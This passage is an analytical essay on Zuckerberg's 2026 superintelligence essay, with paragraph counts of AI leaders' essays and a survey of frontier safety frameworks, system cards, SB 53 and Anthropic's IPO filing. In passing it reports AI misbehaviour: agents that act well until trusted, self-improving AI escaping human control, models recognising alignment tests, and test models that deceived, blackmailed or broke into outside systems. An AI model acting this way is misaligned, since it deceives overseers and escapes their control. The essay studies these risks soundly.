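Zuckerberg treats adoption as proof that agents are aligned, in his narrower sense of serving their users. Billions of users would show this if people adopted only aligned agents, but that premise is hard to accept because people adopt plenty of products that work against them.

Wide use does not prove that a technology is aligned. Social media is the obvious example, and Altman had already used it to illustrate misalignment. Meta's platforms have billions of users, yet a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled people about the platforms' safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people, as Brandtzaeg (2026) recalls in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*. Days before the August essay, a judge in the state ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards addressing the harm from its products, on top of an earlier $375 million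 penalty.

Zuckerberg could reply that people have more reason to be careful with an agent than with a feed, because they give the agent their bank details and medical records, and that they would soon notice if it kept booking the wrong flights. Widespread use would also expose rare faults. If two billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, a fault that occurred in one task in a million would occur 20,000 times a day.

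But users can report only the faults they notice. An agent might choose a slightly worse product because its maker earns money from the seller, and the customer would never see the better one. PPC Land asked whose goals would take priority when a consumer's agent deals with Meta's advertising system, which the essay doesn't address. Zuckerberg's test would be even less likely to detect misalignment in Google DeepMind's imagined programmer, which behaves well until people trust it enough to stop checking, so a billion customers could be satisfied with a system misaligned in this way.

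Developers also would not know whether the agents were trustworthy until billions of people depended on them, and a failure then could affect all of those people.

In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) restated the argument in terms of incentives. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". This version is more modest and more plausible. Customers do give companies a reason to make reliable agents, but that isn't evidence that the companies will succeed.

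### When an agent serves its user against others

An agent can do exactly what its user wants and still harm someone else. A fraudster wants an agent that writes convincing messages to pensioners, and Adler's business owner wants one that replaces the staff. Both users are satisfied and keep using the product, so adoption doesn't measure the harm to others.

Under the safeguards Zuckerberg has in mind, agents would have legal and safety boundaries, victims would have agents of their own, and the police would have more computing power than criminals. In his September post he added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability is the most useful addition because it gives a company a reason to care about people who aren't its customers. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, and nobody can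 sue if the disaster destroys the courts.

His promise of privacy makes some of these safeguards harder to apply. He wants agents to have a fully private mode in which "even Meta" cannot see what people do, but he also wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI. A lab cannot report conversations it cannot read, though it might still detect misuse from payment records or build refusals into the model. Zuckerberg does not discuss how to reconcile the two promises.

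He also uses "balance" differently when he discusses crime. In the thought experiments, safety comes from everybody having the same ability. In the section on misuse, society has to ensure that defenders "always have a greater balance of power and resources", sometimes including better models. This is a sensible way to catch criminals, but it requires the state to stay stronger than any individual, while the essay's central promise is a balance of power that favours individuals. Zuckerberg recognises this as a constant tension in democracy, but he doesn't say how large the government's advantage should be.

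### Defending computers and defending bodies

The case for defence is better in software than in biology. Once an engineer fixes a flaw in a program, a company can copy the fix to millions of computers. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning that a proof would rule out certain kinds of attack. Until then, according to Serious Insights, attackers keep an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect every system, including hospital computers that nobody has updated for years.

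Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Suppose those steps take 60 days and a new disease starts with 100 cases, which double every four days. By the time the vaccine is ready, the number of cases will have doubled 15 times, to about 3.3 million. A more intelligent AI would design the vaccine faster but do little to shorten those 60 days.

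Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical risk than elsewhere, writing that it calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cyberattacks.

If attacks have been rare because few people have both the skill and the motive, as Amodei says, the past is a poor guide, because AI would supply the missing skill. Zuckerberg's evidence also concerns "compounds", which, unlike pathogens, do not reproduce and spread from one victim to the next.

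Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy". PPC Land observed that he sets no threshold for this and doesn't say who would decide. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

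Zuckerberg wants governments to control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster. Amodei makes similar proposals. Controls on dangerous materials keep them from nearly everyone, and Zuckerberg warns against that kind of restriction for AI models. He treats the two differently because he expects materials to be easier to control than knowledge.

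### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg says that billions of trusted agents should be enough for a safe future, but he later describes a case in which they would not be enough. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then be more powerful than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

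He considers whether several such systems might appear at about the same time and check each other, if some were benevolent. But he sees no clear reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people do not direct. He also thinks that no lab can abstain, because any lab that refuses to let its AI use substantial computing power for self-improvement will fall behind.

Zuckerberg proposes limiting the share of total intelligence that such systems may have. To keep people in control, he writes, "the significant majority of intelligence must be directed by people". Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies would together build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

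This is a safety condition in the full sense because the promised future depends on it, as the word "must" makes clear. If people directed only a small part of the world's intelligence, their agents could no longer check the rest, and the cures and inventions would arrive only if the self-improving systems happened to allow it. The condition is also one of the few in the leaders' essays that someone could express as a number.

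That number depends on what people measure. Zuckerberg's condition is about intelligence, but the commitment he describes is about computing power, and his own example shows how far the two can diverge. Let s be the share of computing power that goes to self-improving AI, and let k be how many times more intelligence that AI gets from each unit:

people's share of intelligence = (1 − s) / (1 − s + k × s)

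With his figure of k = 100, the results are as follows.

| Computing power for self-improving AI | Computing power for people | Intelligence that people direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | about 50% |
| 10% | 90% | about 8% |
| 20% | 80% | about 4% |

A company could therefore give people 80 per cent of its computing power and leave them with 4 per cent of the intelligence. The gap would close if the company quickly gave everyone's agents the same improvements, bringing k back towards 1. Zuckerberg does not include this in his condition. A self-improving AI with its own goals might also have reasons to withhold its best ideas.

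In his September post, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta has committed "the significant majority of compute" to serving people and that other labs can do the same. To check this, an outside auditor would need a figure for "significant majority", a record of what each company uses its chips for, and a rule for borderline cases such as training a better personal agent, which both serves users and makes AI more capable. Comparing the company's best internal system with its public one would give a rough estimate of k. Zuckerberg praises independent evaluators in the same post, so he could ask them to do this and publish the results.

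One company's compliance would not be enough, however. The calculation shows that a lab with 1 per cent of the world's computing power could upset the balance if it alone achieved the hundredfold gain. PPC Land pointed out that Zuckerberg proposes no way to verify the allocation across companies.

Zuckerberg also concedes more than he needs to when he writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" directing and advancing its own goals. People can choose the goals of the research and let AI carry it out, as OpenAI says it intends to do. Zuckerberg thinks an AI that sets its own goals is not inherently harmful while people hold the balance of power. He wants labs to observe such a system's objectives carefully and to "coordinate and adjust" if it shows any sign of harmful behaviour. The labs would have to recognise those signs in time, which brings back the technical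 problem of understanding and controlling a single AI. He had hoped to avoid that problem by relying on a balance of power.

### Board approval and early access for government

Zuckerberg writes that no single person, including himself, should decide how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encourages other companies to do the same and would like an industry-wide version.

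Approving the criteria for a release goes further than the board's usual role, which Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* describe as advising management and monitoring its performance. It is also a more definite power than helping to oversee AI development, which one of the board's committees already did under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024).

The directors' independence is limited because Meta is, as Zuckerberg acknowledges, a "founder-controlled company". A board that blocked an important release would be defying the man whose votes largely decide who sits on it. At the annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders considered a proposal to give every share one vote, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary*. It failed, as did every other shareholder proposal, according to a summary of Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Outsiders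 could judge the new arrangement better if Meta published the criteria and the board's findings, but Zuckerberg doesn't promise to publish either.

He also proposes that leading labs give the government intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then use them to look for weaknesses in power grids and other critical systems before the public gets the finished model. This would give them more warning than a review just before release. But a partly trained model may lack abilities the finished one has, so testing a checkpoint could not replace a final test.

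The proposal gives the government information but no veto. Zuckerberg wants to avoid "restricting or delaying" public access because he thinks delay could make the United States lose its lead. Hassabis's standards body, by contrast, could eventually keep a model that failed its tests off the American market.

Meta itself had been slow to accept outside review. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that, less than seven weeks before the essay, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models to the federal government for review. The programme was voluntary, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

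### Supporters and critics

Several people who distrust Meta agreed with part of Zuckerberg's argument. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared access to open-source AI is important for defending voting systems and other public infrastructure against AI hackers. He added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, and hoped for "as much competition as possible". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes him alongside harsher critics. Brandtzaeg, who studies media at the University of Oslo, also thought Zuckerberg was right to reject a single central superintelligence. But he argued that billions of private assistants do not make a democracy, because people would still have to decide together about issues like pandemics and climate change.

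Elon Musk, who has often feuded with Zuckerberg, replied only "cool" to the September post, according to 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). The article placed Zuckerberg closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang than to Amodei, although Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei about using outside evaluators.

Most of the safety critics thought Zuckerberg had answered the wrong question. He had said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Newton agreed that concentrated power is frightening but accused him of turning safety into a matter of who owns AI, when developers were already struggling to control the systems they had. Tech Times, which Shimabukuro also quotes, wrote that an agent that escapes containment "is not safer because its weights are downloadable".

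Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta believed that anyone could control something far more capable than the models that had already hacked other companies. He called for governments to pause advanced AI and pursue scientific breakthroughs with "controllable AI tools", much as Tegmark had proposed in 2024. In July, Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies in asking the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI down.

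## How much of each text is about risk, and where it stands

Casey Newton's complaint that Zuckerberg turned safety into a question of who owns AI is partly a claim about proportion. To check it, we counted paragraphs in his essay and in the other leaders' essays. The figures below are approximate, and another careful reader would classify some paragraphs differently.

### The counting rule

1. Count every paragraph and every list item as one paragraph. Leave out headings, footnotes, thanks and signatures.
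2. Treat a paragraph as being about risk if at least one sentence names a harm that AI might do, proposes a way to prevent one or answers a worry about one. The bare word "safe" is not enough.
3. Put each risk paragraph in one class. "Control" covers misalignment and loss of control. "Misuse" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack or repress others. "Social" covers lost jobs, inequality, the local costs of data centres, and too much power in the hands of a few companies, a government or a rival country. "General" is for paragraphs about risk that don't say which kind.
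4. If a paragraph mentions several kinds, use the first that applies, in the order control, misuse, social.
5. If the author gives one kind of risk its own headed section, put the whole section in that class.

The second rule can overstate how much of a text is about risk, because it counts a long paragraph as a risk paragraph even if only one sentence mentions risk. The fourth rule tends to raise the figure for control, so it does not explain a low one.

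"The Gentle Singularity", which Altman published in June 2025, has 28 paragraphs.

| Paragraphs | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Progress so far and the gains to come | No risk |
| 5 | A small misalignment that affects hundreds of millions of users | Control |
| 6–16 | Forecasts, abundant energy, faster research, robots that build robots | No risk |
| 17 | Whole classes of jobs going away | Social |
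| 18–19 | Why people will find new work and enjoy it | Social |
| 20–21 | New discoveries and how the change will feel | No risk |
| 22 | "Safety issues", then wide access to superintelligence | General |
| 23 | Solving alignment | Control |
| 24 | Spreading superintelligence widely, and defining "collective alignment" | Control |
| 25–28 | OpenAI's work, cheap intelligence and a closing wish | No risk |

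The post has three paragraphs on control, three on social risks, one on risk in general and 21 on none of these. Paragraph 24 is mostly about spreading power, but it counts under control by the fourth rule because its last sentence mentions alignment. Classifying it by its main subject would give two paragraphs on control and four on social risks. Paragraphs 18 and 19 name no harm and only respond to the worry about jobs in paragraph 17. A stricter count would exclude them, reducing the share of the post about risk from 25 to 18 per cent.

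### The results

The first-mention column gives the paragraph number and, in brackets, how far into the text the mention comes. The last column shows whether the final paragraph makes the good future depend on something. Some rows don't add up to 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Text | Paragraphs | Control | Misuse | Social | General | No risk | First mention of alignment or control | Conditional ending |
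|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | 133 | 1% | 4% | 14% | 4% | 77% | 34 (26%) | No |
| Altman, "Reflections", January 2025 | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 92% | 22 (85%) | No |
| Altman, "Three Observations", February 2025 | 26 | 0% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 81% | Never | Yes, on access to AI |
| Altman, "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | 28 | 11% | 0% | 11% | 4% | 75% | 5 (18%) | No, a wish |
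| Meta, "Personal Superintelligence", July 2025 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 8% | 75% | Never | No |
| Altman, "Abundant Intelligence", September 2025 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Never | No |
| Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026 | 162 | 23% | 33% | 23% | 12% | 8% | 23 (14%) | No |
| OpenAI, "Our principles", April 2026 | 25 | 12% | 4% | 20% | 16% | 48% | 19 (76%) | No |
| Altman and Pachocki, "Built for broad benefit", June 2026 | 23 | 22% | 0% | 26% | 4% | 48% | 8 (35%) | Yes, on sharing power |
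| Hassabis, "A Framework for Frontier AI", July 2026 | 16 | 13% | 0% | 6% | 56% | 25% | 4 (25%) | Yes, on safe stewardship |
| Meta, "The Future is for Everyone", August 2026 | 93 | 18% | 12% | 52% | 2% | 16% | 22 (24%) | Yes, on Meta's values prevailing |

The percentages for the shortest texts can change a lot with a single paragraph. One paragraph changes the percentage by 17 points in "Abundant Intelligence" but by less than one point in either of Amodei's essays.

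Risk takes up at most a quarter of the paragraphs in each text from 2024 and 2025, and at least half in every 2026 text. Altman's first essay, "The Intelligence Age", which is not in the table, has only two short passages on risk.

Part of this increase comes from comparing different kinds of text. Amodei set out to write about danger in January 2026, Hassabis was proposing a regulator, and OpenAI's two statements described company policy. Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of the 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei, avoids this problem by using two texts of the same type, since a shareholder letter and testimony to Congress would differ for reasons unrelated to their authors' views. The closest match in the table is between Zuckerberg's two essays for Meta. Risk takes up 25 per cent of the first and 84 per cent of the second, although the second is about ten times as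 long.

Social risks have not displaced technical ones since 2024. Control never took up more than 11 per cent of a text before 2026, and it takes up at least 12 per cent of every text from 2026 on. But social risks take up more space than control in both of OpenAI's 2026 statements and in Zuckerberg's essay. The trend also depends on the starting point, because safety takes up less of OpenAI's principles than of its 2018 charter, as heise found, but more than of Altman's 2025 posts.

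The count partly supports Newton's complaint. Zuckerberg's August essay for Meta has 48 paragraphs on social risks and 17 on control. The 48 include seven on data centres and their neighbours and 11 on keeping America ahead of its rivals, which some readers wouldn't call risks of AI. Without those 18, the count would still be 30 to 17. But Zuckerberg doesn't ignore control, since his essay has more paragraphs on it than all the other texts combined, apart from Amodei's essay on risks.

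Only two of the 134 paragraphs by Altman and OpenAI are classed as misuse, one about mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and one about pathogens and cyberattacks. Misuse is the largest class in Amodei's 2026 essay, with 54 paragraphs to 38 on control, because he writes at length about both terrorists and dictators. Hassabis's count for misuse is zero even though he names cyberattacks and biological threats in two paragraphs. He also mentions control in one and deceptive AI in the other, so the fourth rule puts both under control.

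Alignment or control first comes up about a quarter of the way into three of the essays, but that point is the fourth paragraph of Hassabis's essay, the 22nd of Zuckerberg's August essay and the 34th of Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Only Hassabis's essay and "The Gentle Singularity" mention it in their first five paragraphs. Altman in "Three Observations" and Zuckerberg in "Personal Superintelligence" mention safety near the end but never say that an AI might escape human control or pursue the wrong goals.

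Four texts end with a condition, but only Hassabis's is about safety. He writes that people can enter a golden age "by safely stewarding AGI into the world". The conditions in the other three concern who has access to AI, who holds power and whose values prevail.

### What a count of paragraphs misses

The second paragraph of "Machines of Loving Grace" counts as unrelated to risk because Amodei names no harm in it. Yet it contains the phrase "if everything goes right", which, taken seriously, makes all the essay's later promises conditional. Only one of the 133 paragraphs mentions alignment. The essay's low score for control reflects how little Amodei discusses the problem, not how much his forecasts depend on solving it.

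A high score can overstate a text's concern about risk, because the count includes reassurances as well as warnings. Seven of the eight paragraphs in Zuckerberg's section on jobs are mainly reassuring. He argues, for example, that people always find new problems to work on, and that smaller companies will mean more companies rather than fewer jobs. In the remaining paragraph, he expects a much harder transition if the leading labs are those focused on automating office work, which is a criticism of Meta's competitors.

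Amodei's 30 paragraphs on the economy fall into the same class, but he argues in the opposite direction. He takes four reasons for optimism and doubts each of them:

- Companies may adopt AI slowly, but he thinks this only buys time.
- Workers may move to physical jobs, but AI will also speed up the development of robots.
- Some work may need a human touch, though people already tell chatbots about their personal problems. He is less sure about this one.
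- People may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their wages could still be very low.

Paragraphs also vary in length. Altman's nine-word closing wish in "The Gentle Singularity" counts as much as his 71-word paragraph on solving alignment. A list of five topics in "Machines of Loving Grace" counts as five paragraphs that aren't about risk, though each item is only a few words long.

Counting sentences would reduce this problem. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) did this for the annual reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers took 495 sentences about AI from 2024 filings by large technology companies, 20 randomly chosen companies and 20 companies that had just started listing AI as a risk. Even with this smaller unit, they had to decide which mentions were too vague to count, and they discarded 51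 sentences that were headings or said something like "we use AI", which left 444.

### How other researchers have read these texts

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that large studies of how people talk about AI are still fairly rare, and that many of them look at the news. It describes one by Fast and Horvitz that covered 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Research on company leaders' own texts uses much smaller samples.

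Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He was looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, which he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine". He labelled individual sentences, for example as presenting technology as the driver of progress or promising a utopian future. He also labelled the ways in which the executives responded to concerns about AI. From these labels he gave each text a score for the doctrine and a score against it, and combined them in two ways:

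adherence = score for − score against

balance = smaller score ÷ larger score × 100%

A text that scores 30 for the doctrine and 10 against it has an adherence of 20 and a balance of 33 per cent. A text that scores 25 for and 20 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 80 per cent, which suggests that its author is arguing both sides.

Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of positions among the executives. After ChatGPT launched, their texts became more polarised and generally more favourable to the doctrine. He also found that executives commonly acknowledge a risk just before proposing more technology as the solution. Zuckerberg does this in Meta's August essay when he writes that the long-term answer to risks from scientific discovery is "to accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down". Altman and Pachocki similarly argue that OpenAI needs AI researchers to make progress on alignment.

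An essay can show this pattern without its author evading the risk, because more technology is sometimes the right answer, as when an engineer fixes a bug, and alignment is partly a technical problem. Pérez-Urbina allows for this with his category "Benign Techno-Optimism", for optimists who are aware of technology's limits. He also warns that his scores are a rough guide to where to read more closely and do not measure what anyone believes.

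Barkett used no scores. He read "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" closely and identified four techniques that Altman and Amodei share:

- They deny being prophets while making prophecies.
- They present the arrival of AGI as part of the natural course of history.
- They make genuine concessions about risk but fit them into an optimistic story.
- They make their companies central to the future without presenting them as businesses.

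The third technique, which Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment", helps explain why "Machines of Loving Grace" reads as hopeful even though nearly a quarter of its paragraphs touch on risk. Barkett argues that two rivals have good reasons to sound different, so the similarities probably come at least partly from the position their companies share. Two essays are little evidence for this, and he accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. His sample ends in 2024. Amodei's next long essay is 92 per cent about risk, so its discussion of risk is hard to describe as a concession within an optimistic story, though he ends the essay by saying he believes humanity can win.

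Ben Grosser reads the essays more playfully, by blacking out most of the words. In his version of *The Intelligence Age* (Grosser, 2024), he left one of Altman's sentences visible from "there will also be downsides" to "maximize AI's" and blacked out "benefits while minimizing its harms", so the next visible word is "more".

Grosser did the same to Meta's essay in August 2026. The words "more", "new", "power" and "superintelligence" recur throughout the text he left visible, which draws attention to how often Zuckerberg writes about growth and power. He blacked out all of the thought experiments about lawyers and cybersecurity, on which Zuckerberg's argument largely rests. But neither redaction comes with a rule for which words to keep, so nobody else could repeat the exercise to check the result, and an artist could make the same 6,500-word essay sound fearful by keeping different words.

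## Whether risk belongs in separate documents

"Abundant Intelligence" has no paragraphs on risk, but OpenAI already had a public policy on dangerous AI abilities when Altman wrote the essay. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies, and all four companies publish safety reports on individual models. An essay can reasonably leave some discussion of risk to these documents. Whether it leaves too much depends on what the documents cover and whether the essay's readers know about them.

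### The four frontier safety frameworks

METR, a research group that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

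The relevant documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | Version | Main dangers covered | Promises that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Potentially catastrophic risks from its models | Amodei's "virtual biologist" and a century of medicine in a decade |
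| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Altman's cancer cure and cheap superintelligence for everyone |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse, misalignment, automated AI research | Hassabis's faster drug discovery and radical abundance |
| Meta | 2 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Zuckerberg's superintelligent agent for everyone |

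The promises and the dangers often come from the same ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities that bring risks "in addition to unlocking discoveries", so the framework is also meant to catch a model that gets close to curing cancer. If the safeguards fail, OpenAI must either withhold the model or give access to people who would use it to poison others.

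These documents are mainly for specialists, regulators and the companies' own staff. Anthropic's policy includes safety recommendations for the whole industry and requires the company to publish a roadmap of its safety goals. Anthropic removes parts of the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The full version goes to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake that will elect most of the directors. Anthropic says the trust has also had the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports since April 2026.

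Google DeepMind leaves more to its own judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the framework's stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. But it called the new governance section thin and found little accountability to anyone outside the company.

The frameworks concentrate on extreme harm and don't set out how to help people who lose their jobs or how to prevent a few companies from holding too much power. OpenAI's 2026 statements and Zuckerberg's August essay give those social risks more space than control, so OpenAI and Zuckerberg have no framework to rely on for the risks they discuss most.

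### Reports on individual models

Unlike a framework, which sets rules in advance, a model safety report gives the test results for one system. Anthropic and OpenAI call these reports "system cards", and Google calls them "model cards". Meta calls them "Safety & Preparedness Reports" and published the first for its Muse Spark model. The readers are mostly researchers, journalists and customers who want to know what the company found before release.

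Leaders can later use evidence from these reports in their essays. Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some alignment tests, and Amodei repeated the finding in January 2026. The finding matters for his promises about medicine because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might behave differently in a real laboratory.

The abundance essays are mostly about models that don't exist yet, so companies can't test them. Even a flawless report on Muse Spark would be weak evidence that a superintelligent agent will be safe.

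### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

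SB 53 mostly lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers turned a practice the companies had started into a duty, which makes it harder for companies to drop it quietly.

OpenAI now has one framework for its own purposes, the Preparedness Framework, and another for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the second in May, it explained that the first was still the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into the four categories named in the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no separate category for the last two. In this case, regulation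 made OpenAI's public documents more explicit about a condition on which all of Altman's promises depend.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule isn't limited to frameworks, so it could in principle apply to an essay. It gives leaders a reason to be accurate, but also to say little, because a vague essay is harder to prove false.

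Stock market law, by contrast, requires a company that wants to sell shares to the American public to list the main risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves out an important one. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include everything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the first such disclosure from a company whose leader has written a long abundance essay.

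Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's section is about three and a half times as long as Amodei's essay on risks. At 250 words a minute, it would take more than four and a half hours to read, while "The Gentle Singularity" would take about seven minutes.

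Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that despite this length, the filing discusses harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills, although a doctor whose skills have faded is a danger to patients. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, pointed out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. He wants it to publish a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

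### Loss of control in a filing and in an essay

Amodei signed "The Adolescence of Technology" himself, while the filing is a company document. But he is the company's chief executive, and the two came out nine months apart. The table compares their passages on AI acting on its own aims. The filing's wording comes from Mills and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

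| | Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen | Training gives a model strange, persistent and destructive behaviour | Systems "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
| Evidence | Experiments in which Claude deceived, blackmailed and cheated | Behaviour resembling blackmail, and four models that got into outside companies' systems during tests |
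| How likely it is | "Our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully | "Could" and "may" |
| What people stand to lose | Humanity's future | Humanity's future, and money that no insurer may be able to cover |

Amodei's essay explains how a model might go wrong much better than the filing does. He describes the experiments, considers objections and proposes defences. The filing has more recent evidence because Anthropic had to disclose the four break-ins. However, Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

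The filing is also clearer about whether people could keep control of AI that builds its own successors, which neither of Amodei's essays discusses. Anthropic warns investors that a flaw in today's models could pass into later ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models", and that the company might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes both passages.

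This is an important condition for the 2024 promises, because if a flawed model helps build the virtual biologist, the biologist may have the same flaw. The warning is on page 28 of the filing, where investors can find it, but not in the essay about cures.

However, the legal language makes the danger sound ordinary. Anthropic writes that if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, this "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents", a phrase that could also be used about a chemical plant. Before the filing came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the style by warning that there was no guarantee the company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan notes, and that figure would be much more useful to an investor than the word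 "could".

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both may be right, since Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was judging it as someone who had followed Anthropic's statements for years.

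### Which documents mention each other

Amodei's 2026 essay names the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes Anthropic's system cards, so readers can look them up. "Machines of Loving Grace" does not mention the policy, although it was a year old and Anthropic revised it that same month. None of Altman's five posts from 2024 and 2025 names the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had issued version 2 less than two months before "The Gentle Singularity". Hassabis's July essay does not mention his lab's paper on AGI safety. Meta's August essay has no links or references.

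References in the other direction, from the companies' frameworks to the benefits of AI, are much easier to find. Meta opens its framework by promising to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", then adds, "Realizing this will require highly capable AI systems that are reliable, robust, and secure." OpenAI begins both of its frameworks with its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced a new version of Google DeepMind's framework by praising AI's contributions to mathematics, biology and astronomy.

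In its filing, Anthropic also tells investors that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Turner (2026) quotes these passages in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The main quotation on Anthropic's website for the share sale makes such benefits conditional with the words "If managed well", which are about as vague as the 2024 phrase "if everything goes right".

The imbalance probably arises because anyone writing a safety policy has to explain why the company is building something dangerous, and the explanation is the benefits. Someone writing about cures is under no similar pressure to mention safety tests.

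### Reasons to keep the documents apart

The readers of these documents need different things. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs a threshold and a test procedure, and a regulator needs commitments exact enough to enforce. Most people who read a blog post about the future would stop reading if it included either, which would defeat the post's purpose.

Separate documents can also be more precise than a phrase like "if we get this right", because a framework can specify a test and who carries it out. Some details should also be left out of an essay because they would show attackers how a company's defences work.

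Policies also need to change as researchers learn more. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 to 3.4 in less than three years. Essays usually stay as first published. When Amodei's views on regulation changed in 2026, he wrote a new essay.

Frequent revision is a weakness too, because a company can loosen a policy without telling the people who trusted its essay. GovAI thought Anthropic's large revision in early 2026 was, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. Even if GovAI is right, anyone who had relied on the earlier commitments would need to hear about the change.

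### Reasons to keep them together

Readers are much more likely to miss a safety condition when it is in a separate document, because most people who come across a promise will never see the policy behind it. Fortune left out Hassabis's condition, "done right", even though it was in the same sentence as his prediction of a golden era.

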